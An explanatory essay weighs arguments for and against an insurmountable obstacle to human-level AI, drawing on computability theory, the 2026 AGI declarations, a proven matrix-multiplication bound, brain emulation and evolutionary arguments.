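# Is there an insurmountable obstacle to human-level AI? The arguments, and what the history of technology says about betting on one

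## The two claims, and what would count as an insurmountable obstacle

Human-level artificial intelligence, now usually called artificial general intelligence or AGI, means a machine that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as they do it. Researchers have been trying to build such a machine since the mid-twentieth century, and critics have argued for just as long that nobody can. In late 2026 the two camps are unusually far apart. The president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia say that AGI is already here, while some scholars still hold that mathematics rules it out.

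People in this dispute usually make two claims together. The possibility claim is that nothing known in logic, physics or computer science rules out human-level AI. The betting claim is that the history of technology, especially in the last century, makes it unwise to count on an insurmountable obstacle appearing. The usual example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power shortly before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

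Neither claim implies the other. Many things that physics allows never get built, or get built and then abandoned, because they cost too much or too few people want them. Someone could therefore accept the possibility claim and still bet that AI will stall for fifty years. The betting claim could also be true, with people who counted on roadblocks having mostly lost, and human-level AI could still be the exception because of a theorem that nobody has found yet.

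Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, similarly separate the question of whether non-biological intelligence is possible from people's assumptions about time frames and the course of technology. They also cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that AI could lead to a radically different future for humanity only if present trends in technology continue and superintelligence (intelligence well beyond the human level) is feasible. Bostrom thought both conditions were likely, though neither was guaranteed.

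The language of betting comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he wrote that "we cannot insure against future catastrophe simply by betting against human ingenuity." He was answering *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, a report by AI researchers, which said there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." Russell took this as a denial that human-level or superhuman AI could exist, and as far as he knew, serious people in the field had never publicly denied it before. He complained that the report gave no argument or evidence for the sentence, and compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

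Russell's reading is a little stronger than the text, which includes the word "probably" and may only have been meant to dismiss film plots. His remark still holds, because it is about insurance. A homeowner who skips fire insurance because the house will probably not burn is still unprotected if it does. The remark requires only some real chance of human-level AI, together with high stakes. Russell does not prove that such AI is possible, but he asks how anyone could ever get evidence that the brain is the best thinking device that matter can form.

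### Algorithms, Turing machines and trained networks

Many arguments for an obstacle are about what algorithms can and cannot do. An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of instructions so exact that someone could follow them without understanding their purpose. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device that made this idea precise enough for proofs. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. Nobody has found a step-by-step procedure that a Turing machine could not carry out, given enough time. A proof that no Turing machine can do something therefore applies to every computer program.

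A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. It takes in numbers that stand for words or pixels, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sums through a simple curve or cut-off. It repeats this through many layers to produce an output. To train the network, engineers run examples through it, measure how far each output is from the wanted one, and repeatedly nudge every weight in the direction that shrinks the error. Nobody writes the rules the finished network uses to translate a sentence. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman traces the idea of a machine that learns to a paper Turing wrote in 1950. As he recalls it, Turing thought that no programmer could write down rules for answering every question, and proposed a "child machine" that would learn from a teacher's rewards and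 punishments.

Whether an argument against AI applies to today's systems often depends on whether it assumes that programmers must write the rules. A trained network runs as an algorithm on an ordinary computer, so a theorem about all algorithms applies to it. The argument that programmers will never manage to write down the rules of human thought doesn't apply, because no programmer had to write them down to build the network.

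### What "human-level" asks for

Under Turing's standard, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges messages with it and with a person cannot tell which is which. By that definition there is no insurmountable obstacle, because machines have already passed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), published by an association of AI researchers called the AGI Society, assesses OpenAI's newest model against the tests that researchers have proposed over the years. For Turing's test, it cites evidence from earlier GPT models.

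Most of the current dispute is about a wider standard, the whole range of cognitive work, which people define differently. Fisher and Severini ask for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence "across a range of different tasks", which is fairly loose. OpenAI's definition is stricter, requiring systems that are generally smarter than humans. A machine would pass computer scientist Nils Nilsson's Employment Test if it could do the jobs people get paid for, and the Robot Student Test if it could enrol at a university and earn a degree.

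Many jobs involve physical work. The Coffee Test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A system that proves new theorems can fail this test because it has no arm. Anyone who includes physical work in the definition of AGI will therefore say it is further off, and the obstacle they have in mind will partly be robotics.

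A definition of human-level AI can also include price. A machine that matches a lawyer at a thousand times the lawyer's fee meets the cognitive standard but would have little effect on the legal profession. If the definition says "at no more than a person's cost", then whether a machine qualifies depends on wages and the prices of chips and electricity, and the answer can change from one year to the next even if the machine's abilities don't.

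People also confuse how general a system is with how clever it is, as Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (networks that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI arrived with those models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since before the term was popular, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn. Both can be right about the same machine, since Agüera y Arcas is judging how broad its abilities are and Bach is judging how efficiently it learns.

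Majumdar (2026) makes the most thorough attack on these definitions in *The Relativity of AGI*. He argues that "human-level" fails because people's abilities vary widely and suit a rather narrow set of circumstances; people are very bad at large-scale arithmetic, for example. "Able to solve any problem" fails because some problems have no algorithm. Majumdar would require anyone claiming AGI to specify the family of tasks, how often each kind of task comes up, how performance is scored, and how much computing, memory and time the machine may use. He also proves that even a tiny shift in the mix of tasks can be enough to stop a system from qualifying as AGI. He calls claims without those details "not false but undefined". That is a fair criticism of much of what companies announce, but it gives no reason to think that a machine could not meet a fully specified claim.

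### The declarations of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Brockman told reporters that he would leave readers to decide whether it qualified as AGI, but added, "I think we're there." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the remark alongside OpenAI's definition of AGI. Brockman ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era," according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026).

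He was vaguer when reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had depended on it) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the exchange and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra, the model before it or the one after it would cross most people's threshold.

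Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, said more bluntly that "AGI has arrived," as Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors. It was Huang's second announcement of AGI that year, as TechSpot pointed out in *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

Two days after Huang's statement the AGI Society published its comparison. Neither man, it found, had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and in any case "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." What exists is a pile of partial measures, and Astra's scores on them are uneven: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Several of the abilities on the society's list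 nobody had directly tested in Astra at all. (The makers of one prominent test, ARC-AGI-3, warn that even a perfect score on it would not prove AGI.)

The society also cautions that feats by several systems do not show that a single system can do them all. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, appeared within days of the two statements, but an unreleased model stronger than Astra produced it. Astra only formalized and checked it.

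Both speakers have a commercial interest in the word, so their statements alone are weak evidence. The test scores are better evidence, though they settle whether machines meet only some of the definitions. A machine that already meets a definition proves the possibility claim for that definition.

### Four kinds of obstacle

People who expect AI to fall short of some standard can mean quite different things by an obstacle.

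| Kind | What stands in the way | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Principled barrier | A fact of logic, mathematics or physics | Nothing, unless the supposed fact is wrong |
| Practical obstacle | Cost, slowness or difficulty for now | Money, time or skill |
| Method limit | A limit on one way of building the thing | A different way of building it |
| Chosen stop | A decision by people who could go on | A change of mind, or a builder who never agreed |

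Strictly speaking, only a barrier in principle is insurmountable, because practical obstacles and decisions to stop depend on circumstances that can change. Still, a practical obstacle can be so large that it might as well be insurmountable for anyone alive today, and a decision to stop can last as long as people keep to it.

Real cases are messier than the table. Perpetual motion is the easiest case. A machine that delivers work for ever without fuel would violate the conservation of energy, whatever its design, so a patent examiner can reject the application without finding the mechanical flaw. The barrier is very secure because the physics behind it is, though that physics rests on observation rather than proof.

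The halting problem has been proved unsolvable. Solving it would require a single program, H, that takes the text of any program together with an input and always reports correctly whether that program would eventually stop or run for ever on that input. Turing's 1936 paper contains the essential argument that no such program exists. If someone had written H, they could use it to write a second program, D, which takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs for ever if H reports "stops", and stops if H reports "runs for ever". When D is given its own text, whatever H reports about D is wrong, so H cannot exist.

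The theorem rules out a single program that is right about every case. Programs can still settle many useful cases, and engineers use such programs. A human-level machine would need no more than that, since nobody has shown that people can settle every case either. So when Majumdar uses the halting problem against the definition "able to solve any problem", he rules out a standard that no human meets. Similarly, his theorem that no computable procedure can certify AGI without ever making a mistake or leaving a case undecided rules out a perfect certifier, but the machine may still exist without being certified.

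The obstacle to turning lead into gold was once a method limit and is now a practical one. An atom is gold because it has 79 protons in its nucleus. Lead has 82, and chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around the nucleus. The alchemists' acids and furnaces could therefore never have worked, and a nineteenth-century chemist could easily have mistaken this method limit for a principled barrier. Particle accelerators can knock three protons out of a lead nucleus, and physicists at CERN have detected the resulting gold, in quantities far too small to see. A practical obstacle remains because the gold costs vastly more to make than anyone would pay for it.

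Supersonic airliners belong in two rows of the table. Concorde carried paying passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, so physics permits it, but no airline has offered a supersonic service since. Fuel was expensive and there were few seats to spread the cost over. The United States had also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which shrank the market and kept the cost per seat high. It is hard to say how much of the outcome was due to economics and how much to choice. Either way, the case should worry anyone who assumes that a technology is bound to happen because it is possible.

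### What a proven barrier looks like

A mathematical result from November 2026 gives a new example of a principled barrier. It concerns matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in neural networks. A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices by the textbook method takes about *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that needs only about *n*^2.81 operations because it shares work between the entries. That set off a search for the smallest possible power, called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries to fill in.

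Many researchers expected the true exponent to be exactly 2, partly as a matter of taste. "I want the exponent to be two because it's beautiful," the computer scientist Chris Umans said in Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Inch Closer to Matrix Multiplication Goal* (2021), and he admitted that scientific and wishful thinking are hard to tell apart here. By 2024, decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371, and progress had slowed to changes in the later decimal places.

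Progress then came quickly. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that OpenAI's AI-generated mathematics brought the exponent below 2.258 in late September and to 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October. Human researchers soon re-proved the result in their own ways, and Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*, wrote the method out as a concrete procedure. Three of those researchers, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, also showed that this style of argument could never get below 9/4. This was a limit on the method, so a quite different technique might still have reached 2.

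On 24 November OpenAI ruled that out with a proof that no algorithm of any kind can beat an exponent of 9/4, whatever number system the entries come from. For every size *n* from 2 upward, a procedure built from the ordinary arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For a thousand-by-thousand grid, that minimum is about 2.8 million, while the textbook method uses a billion.

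The proof works by contradiction. If some algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly compress a certain kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. The repeated compression would make the network smaller than a separate theorem allows. OpenAI formalized the value of the exponent in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) documents that an outside group has since rebuilt the formal proof from scratch and run it through two separate checking programs.

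An obstacle of this quality rules out an exact result for every method of a stated kind, including methods nobody has thought of. Its scope is also exact. The exponent describes only how the number of operations grows as matrices grow without bound. Quanta Magazine (2022) explained, when the record exponent was near 2.37, that the methods with the best exponents overtake simpler ones only for enormous matrices. Maier therefore expects no change in practical computing. So matrix multiplication, the central operation of modern AI, now has a permanent, proven limit that has not slowed AI down.

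The episode also shows the difference between not knowing of a barrier and knowing that there is none. Until 24 November 2026 nobody knew of anything that kept the exponent above 2, and many experts thought 2 was within reach in principle. They were wrong, because the barrier had existed all along. The opposite mistake was just as easy to make. Anyone who had concluded from the long stall near 2.37 that the exponent could go no lower would have been proved wrong in September.

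The possibility claim about AI is of the weaker sort, that people have looked for a barrier and nobody has found one that holds. The strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked and how easy a barrier would be to find. Proofs that cover every possible method are rare and difficult even for a problem as clearly defined as multiplying grids of numbers, and "the whole range of cognitive work" is far less clearly defined. Failure to find such a proof for AI is therefore only moderate evidence that none exists. An example of human-level AI, or of something similar enough to it, would be better evidence.

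### A check on arguments that prove too much

In 2017, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, several of whom worked on the risks of advanced AI, released an April Fools' Day paper called *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*. It gives seven arguments that no machine could ever be larger than a human, each a parody of something people say about intelligence. One is that engineers can never build anything that outgrows the human body, because biologists do not fully understand how the body grows. Another is that "human-level largeness" has no clear meaning, since it could refer to height, weight or volume. The paper also argues that humans are already universally large, because they can stand on chairs, and that a machine and a person together will always be larger than the machine alone. For the last argument, the paper cites quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result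 about the limits of formal proof, then presents some irrelevant equations and states that the remaining details are too technical to include.

The joke works because large machines exist. We can test a serious argument in the same way, by keeping its reasoning, replacing the machine with something that already exists, and checking whether the argument would rule that out too. If it would, either a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow.

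Russell applies the same check to an argument by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people do, so by Kelly's reasoning "smarter than a chimpanzee" would also be meaningless, even though people's intelligence gives them power over chimpanzees.

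Genuine barriers pass the check because they don't rule out anything that already exists. Conservation of energy is consistent with every engine ever run, the halting theorem with every existing program, and the bound on matrix multiplication with every known method of multiplying matrices.

An argument that fails the check may still have a true conclusion, or it may depend on a real difference between the two cases. A crane beats a person on height, weight and volume, so it hardly matters which of them "large" refers to, whereas Astra is far ahead of most people on some tests and middling on others. Complaints about vagueness therefore have more force against the announcements of September 2026 than they would against calling a crane large. For most arguments about AI, though, the natural substitute for the machine is a human brain, and if the same reasoning would show that a brain cannot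 think, the reasoning contains a mistake.

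## The argument from the human brain

Everyone accepts one example of a physical object with human-level intelligence, and that is the human brain. The existence argument uses the example to defend the possibility claim. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. Human brains produce general intelligence.
3. Whatever one physical process produces, another can reproduce.
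4. So no law of nature forbids a machine with general intelligence.

The University of Liverpool's *Brief Introduction to the Philosophy of AI* says that if any form of materialism is true, people already are intelligent machines, and it "isn't very interesting" to ask whether anyone could build one.

Everyone agrees that brains consist of matter, but not that matter alone explains how people think. If Descartes was right that a non-physical mind steers the body, a perfect copy of the brain's matter might not be intelligent. The evidence against him is that anaesthetics, strokes and electrodes all change how people think, in ways that depend on which tissue they affect. In *The Singularity*, even Chalmers (2010), a philosopher with some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for the strong kind of dualism this objection needs, in which something non-physical changes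 what the brain does and nobody could emulate or create it artificially. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled, though.

The step from brains to general intelligence also needs a small correction, because a brain that grew up with no body, company or language would not do much cognitive work. Some of Chalmers's critics objected that AI would lack these things. In his reply, also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answers that engineers can give a machine a robot body and other intelligent systems for company, or can simulate the surroundings along with the brain. That takes more work, but bodies and cultures are as physical as neurons, so the argument still holds.

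Most of the difficulty is in the claim that another process can reproduce what a brain produces. If that process uses the same kinds of atoms in the same arrangement, the claim is close to undeniable. Parents already make human-level intelligence out of ordinary matter (Chalmers calls biological reproduction the "currently standard method"). But people who ask about AI usually mean a computer, so they need some reason to think that chips can also produce the intelligence that cells produce.

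### The Church–Turing thesis and Deutsch's principle

People often give the Church–Turing thesis as that reason. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can do anything that what logicians call an effective method can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method as, in effect, an algorithm that a person could carry out with paper and pencil. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church arrived at equivalent versions of the thesis independently in 1936, when a "computer" was a clerk who did sums.

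The evidence for the thesis is very good. No one has found a counterexample, and several very different definitions of computation turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The philosopher Saul Kripke thought the thesis could be proved, while Turing thought that every argument for it came down to an appeal to intuition. Turing wrote of a closely related statement that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", and the encyclopedia's revised entry quotes this remark with approval.

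The Church-Turing thesis, whether or not it has been proved, is about what a clerk can compute by rote. It leaves open whether a computer can imitate a brain, because a brain might do things that no clerk could do by rote. People infer that a computer can imitate a brain from the thesis often enough that the mistake has a name, the Church-Turing fallacy. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher describes his astonishment at finding the fallacy in his own entry on artificial intelligence in a new encyclopedia.

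The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle that does cover brains. *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (Deutsch, 1985) states that a universal computing machine "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate any finite physical system that could really exist. A simulation is perfect if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original. A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate every system in classical physics, because quantities there vary continuously and a finite string of symbols cannot specify every possible starting state. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it satisfies the principle, given what physicists know about the forces in nature. It may do some tasks faster than a Turing machine, but it cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot.

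Deutsch explicitly presented his principle as a claim about the world. He compared it to the conservation of energy, which no single experiment could refute but which would have to be abandoned if a well-tested theory contradicted it. In a later essay on the Oxford Martin School's site, he concluded from the principle that AGI "must be possible", and also complained that the field had made no progress in six decades.

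That "must" is too strong. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also called *The Church-Turing Thesis*, discuss a more modest version, that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system as accurately as anyone likes, but even this is an open question. One imagined exception is a traveller who falls towards a rotating black hole while a computer runs on Earth. Gravity slows the traveller's clock so much that the computer's endless future fits into an hour of the traveller's time, and the traveller learns whether the program ever stops. Copeland and Shagrir know of no evidence that anything in the actual universe violates a still stronger version of the thesis, but they think it is premature to assert that version. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, reject Deutsch's principle altogether.

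How much of this the existence argument needs depends on what sort of machine it is about.

| Claim | Standing | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| A Turing machine can do whatever a rule-following clerk can do | Accepted by nearly everyone, with disputed proofs | Neither version of the argument |
| A universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system | Conjecture about physics | Neither, though it would be enough for a quantum computer |
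| A Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system as closely as anyone likes | Conjecture about physics | Neither, though it would be enough for an ordinary computer |
| A computer can reproduce whatever in the brain matters for intelligent behaviour | Unproved, and weaker than the row above | AI on ordinary computers |
| People can build some physical device that does what brains do | Unproved, and weaker again | AI of any kind |

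The physicist Roger Penrose argues that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can simulate. If he is right, human-level AI can't run on the ordinary computers the industry now uses, but Chalmers points out that engineers might still achieve it by building a device that uses the same quantum processes.

The simulation doesn't have to be perfect either. Real neurons are noisy, and the same brain would act a little differently if it lived through the same morning twice. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, distinguishes emulating a particular brain from emulating a brain of that type, and argues that failing to emulate a particular brain would not show that brains aren't computers. Emulating the type is enough for AI, which doesn't need to predict what a particular person will say.

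None of these principles limits how long a simulation can take. A computer that needed a billion years to imitate one second of thought would satisfy the more modest version of Deutsch's principle, even though it would be useless.

### Chalmers's prediction and its exceptions

Chalmers tries to derive a forecast from the existence argument, mainly through emulation, by which he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that it consists of parts that interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. He holds that emulating it would produce AI of at least human level, and concludes that, "absent defeaters", there will be such AI before long.

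"Before long" means within centuries, which makes the claim easier to defend than most forecasts about AI. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. He also measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so he can set aside the objection that an emulation might act intelligently without understanding anything.

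A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from creating other intelligent beings when they have the ability to do so. Chalmers lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A nuclear war might wreck the technology, or people might decide that such machines are a bad idea and stop the research. He insists that the list is limited, since defining a defeater as "whatever prevents AI" would make the conclusion empty.

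The limit is harder to maintain than Chalmers suggests. In a footnote he concedes that a shortage of resources might count either as a defeater or as a sign that people never had the ability, and in his reply to critics he counts it as a defeater. But a shortage of resources is what most doubters in 2026 expect. If it counts as a defeater, his conclusion is compatible with AI stalling for as long as chips and electricity stay expensive, and someone who bets on a stall need not disagree with him.

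The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a related complaint in *Much Ado About Not Very Much*, where he wondered why anyone thought it was time to decide what might be possible in principle, and whether that was even the important question. What is possible in principle matters for the possibility claim, because a sound existence argument would rule out every in-principle barrier at once. It matters much less for the betting claim, which is about what people will be able to do.

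### How far brain emulation has got

Neuroscientists have to know what is in a brain before they can emulate it, and they have started with small brains. To make a wiring map, or connectome, they cut tissue into extremely thin slices, photograph each slice with an electron microscope, and trace every neuron from slice to slice. They also mark the synapses, where one neuron passes signals to another.

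| Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Map published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 302 | About 5,000, plus links to muscles | 1986 |
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | About 139,000 | About 50 million | 2024 |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | Over 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | About 500 million | 2025 |
| Human, whole brain | About 86 billion | Around 100 trillion | None |

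A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's, and its volume is more than a million times that of the piece of mouse brain that has been mapped. But people traced the worm's neurons by hand over more than a decade, while software did most of the tracing for the fly and the mouse.

The worm is the more sobering case, because its wiring map has been available for forty years and modellers spent decades failing to build a faithful simulation from it. Part of the reason became clear in 2023, when Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues at Princeton activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded which others responded. The signals often spread in ways the map did not predict. Some neurons release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with, and a wiring map doesn't show those connections.

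A connectome also comes from dead tissue, so it shows which neurons touch but gives only a rough idea of how strongly one affects another. It leaves out how those strengths change as the animal learns, which is presumably a large part of what an intelligent brain does. The mouse project made up for some of this by recording about 75,000 neurons while the living animal watched videos, then mapping the same piece of cortex.

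Even so, a bare map can be useful. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly connectome into a computer model, treating every neuron as the same simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the neurons that make a fly extend its feeding tube became active, and most of the predictions they tested in real flies were correct. The model covered only a few reflexes and left out hormones and learning, but it suggests that an emulation might be able to ignore a good deal of biology, which would make Chalmers's forecast easier to meet.

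Chalmers himself expects slow progress. His "seat-of-the-pants estimates" allow the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections well, another century for whatever else inside the neurons turns out to matter, and a third century for the body and its environment. So far, the maps show a huge practical obstacle, made up of scale and missing measurements. If human-level AI depended on copying a brain, a bet against it this century would look fairly safe.

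### What evolution spent, and how lucky it was

Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". He reasons that if a process without foresight could do that, people, who can plan, should be able to do it much faster.

One approach is to repeat evolution on a computer by generating random variations on a program, keeping the best, and starting again. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate how much computing power that would take. The world has about 10^19 insects, and giving each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly makes 10^24 neurons. They add another factor of ten for all other animals. They allow for a billion years of evolution, which is longer than nervous systems have existed, so the computer must run a billion times faster than life to fit that history into one year.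 A very simple model of a neuron takes 1,000 operations per second, which brings the total to 10^37 operations per second. Their estimates range from 10^31 to 10^44, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are.

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10^16 FLOPS. Computers have since improved by a few powers of ten, which closes little of the gap, and they calculated that even a century of continued growth at the usual pace would not close it.

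Evolution was wasteful, however. It wasn't directed at intelligence, much of the selection came from things like the arms race between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could skip all that. Shulman and Bostrom admit that they cannot say whether this would cut the computation needed by 5 powers of ten or 25. The calculation therefore doesn't show that artificial evolution is hopeless, only that the evolution of human intelligence is no reason to expect engineers to succeed by the same method.

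Evolution's success might still be a sign that the problem is not terribly hard for engineers using other methods. Shulman and Bostrom's best-known objection is to this inference. Suppose that only one in 10^1000 planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as people on Earth do, because anyone who asks the question must be somewhere that intelligence evolved. So knowing that intelligence evolved here may not help us estimate how likely that was.

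Whether it reveals anything depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a story in which God tosses a coin. On heads he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and on tails he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if someone had picked you at random from everyone who exists. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1%. Since you are in one of those rooms, you should think heads a hundred times more likely than tails. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence that there are more people. This favours tails by a hundred to one, which cancels the first effect and returns you to even odds.

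The Self-Indication Assumption strongly favors the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does has vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should "happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent" that intelligence isn't extremely hard to evolve, even if other evidence favored the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption. But a rule that produces so much confidence from so little observation should make people wary. It also implies that if there was any chance to begin with that the universe holds infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that it does.

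The Self-Sampling Assumption gives no such boost, so its users have to look at details of the fossil record that the selection effect does not guarantee. The most helpful is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability. Observers are bound to find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not in animals as distantly related as octopuses. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless learn, remember and use tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and elephants seem comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes. Getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal therefore can't have required a freak accident each time.

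Convergence has limits as evidence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and evolving neurons may have been the unlikely step. Their brains might also work in a way that can't be scaled up to the human level, much as a chess program's methods don't extend to law. No second species has reached human-level intelligence, but this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to reach it tends to take over the planet and leave no room for another.

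Timing offers a second clue. Suppose many people each get an hour to open a row of locks by trial and error, and some of the locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours. Only the people who open every lock report back. The economist Robin Hanson showed that in these reports, the hard locks all seem to have taken about equally long, and the time left at the end is about as long as each hard lock took. The more hard locks there are, the less time is left.

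Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and the planet will stay habitable for perhaps another billion. If intelligence had required seven extremely unlikely steps, only 21% of the planets that produced it would have done so this early. The model behind this estimate rules out hundreds of such steps. It also implies, with high confidence, that at most one occurred in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor.

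The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing to argue the other way. Nothing obvious connects how long intelligence takes to evolve with how long a star keeps a planet habitable, so the two are unlikely to be nearly equal. Intelligence did not come early in Earth's life, so Carter concluded that it normally takes far longer to evolve than a planet has, and that it evolved on Earth by luck. Shulman and Bostrom accept that this counts against very easy evolution. They conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. Chalmers now ranks it second, behind the argument from emulation.

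All of this concerns how difficult human-level AI would be to build. Even if the odds were one in 10^1000, human brains would still be physical objects, and the existence argument would stand. Emulation would be unaffected too, because copying a brain does not require repeating the luck that produced it.

### Birds, aeroplanes and pigs

AI researchers may not need to copy the brain. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes simulating an ability, or getting the same results by any method, from emulating it, or getting them in the same way. He argues that simulation is enough for human-level AI. People differ in intelligence, so there is no single "generic brain" to match, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. He quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence."

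The trained networks behind the declarations of September 2026 suggest that AI can do human cognitive work without emulating the brain, though they are evidence only for whatever share of that work they can now do. Their designers borrowed the loose idea of connected units from the brain, but nobody mapped a cortex to build them.

The usual comparison is with flight. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in the 1970s that birds, bats and insects had proved flight possible long before people managed it. Aeroplanes then flew with rigid wings and engines. *Artificial Intelligence* (2009) extends the comparison by proposing a science of intelligence modelled on aerodynamics, with general laws that would apply to both people and machines.

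The comparison between birds and aeroplanes supports the idea that a function can sometimes be separated from the mechanism that first performed it. It is less useful for judging how hard the separation will be. Engineers have a theory of lift that applies equally to feathers and aluminium, but nobody has an equally good theory of intelligence. Aeroplanes also match only some of birds' abilities. They carry far more and fly far faster, but no airliner can land on a twig or refuel on seeds. Similarly, a machine could be far better than people at some cognitive tasks and hopeless at others, and so fall short of the full range of human abilities.

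Flight is also a hand-picked example. Nuclear fusion has powered the sun for billions of years, yet engineers still have no fusion power station supplying homes. The sun's mass is about 330,000 times the Earth's, and its gravity holds the fuel together in a way engineers can't copy. A natural example proves that something can happen under certain conditions, but builders still have to recreate those conditions or find a way around them.

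The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a good example of how hard it can be to get around an obstacle. In a 2007 essay about natural selection, he asked why pigs don't have wings, and answered that there is nowhere on a pig to put them. A flying pig would need a lighter body, different muscles and a different metabolism. Evolution works by small successive changes, so it cannot redesign the whole animal at once. Birds prove that animals can fly, but a farmer could not breed flying pigs by selecting the best jumpers in each litter.

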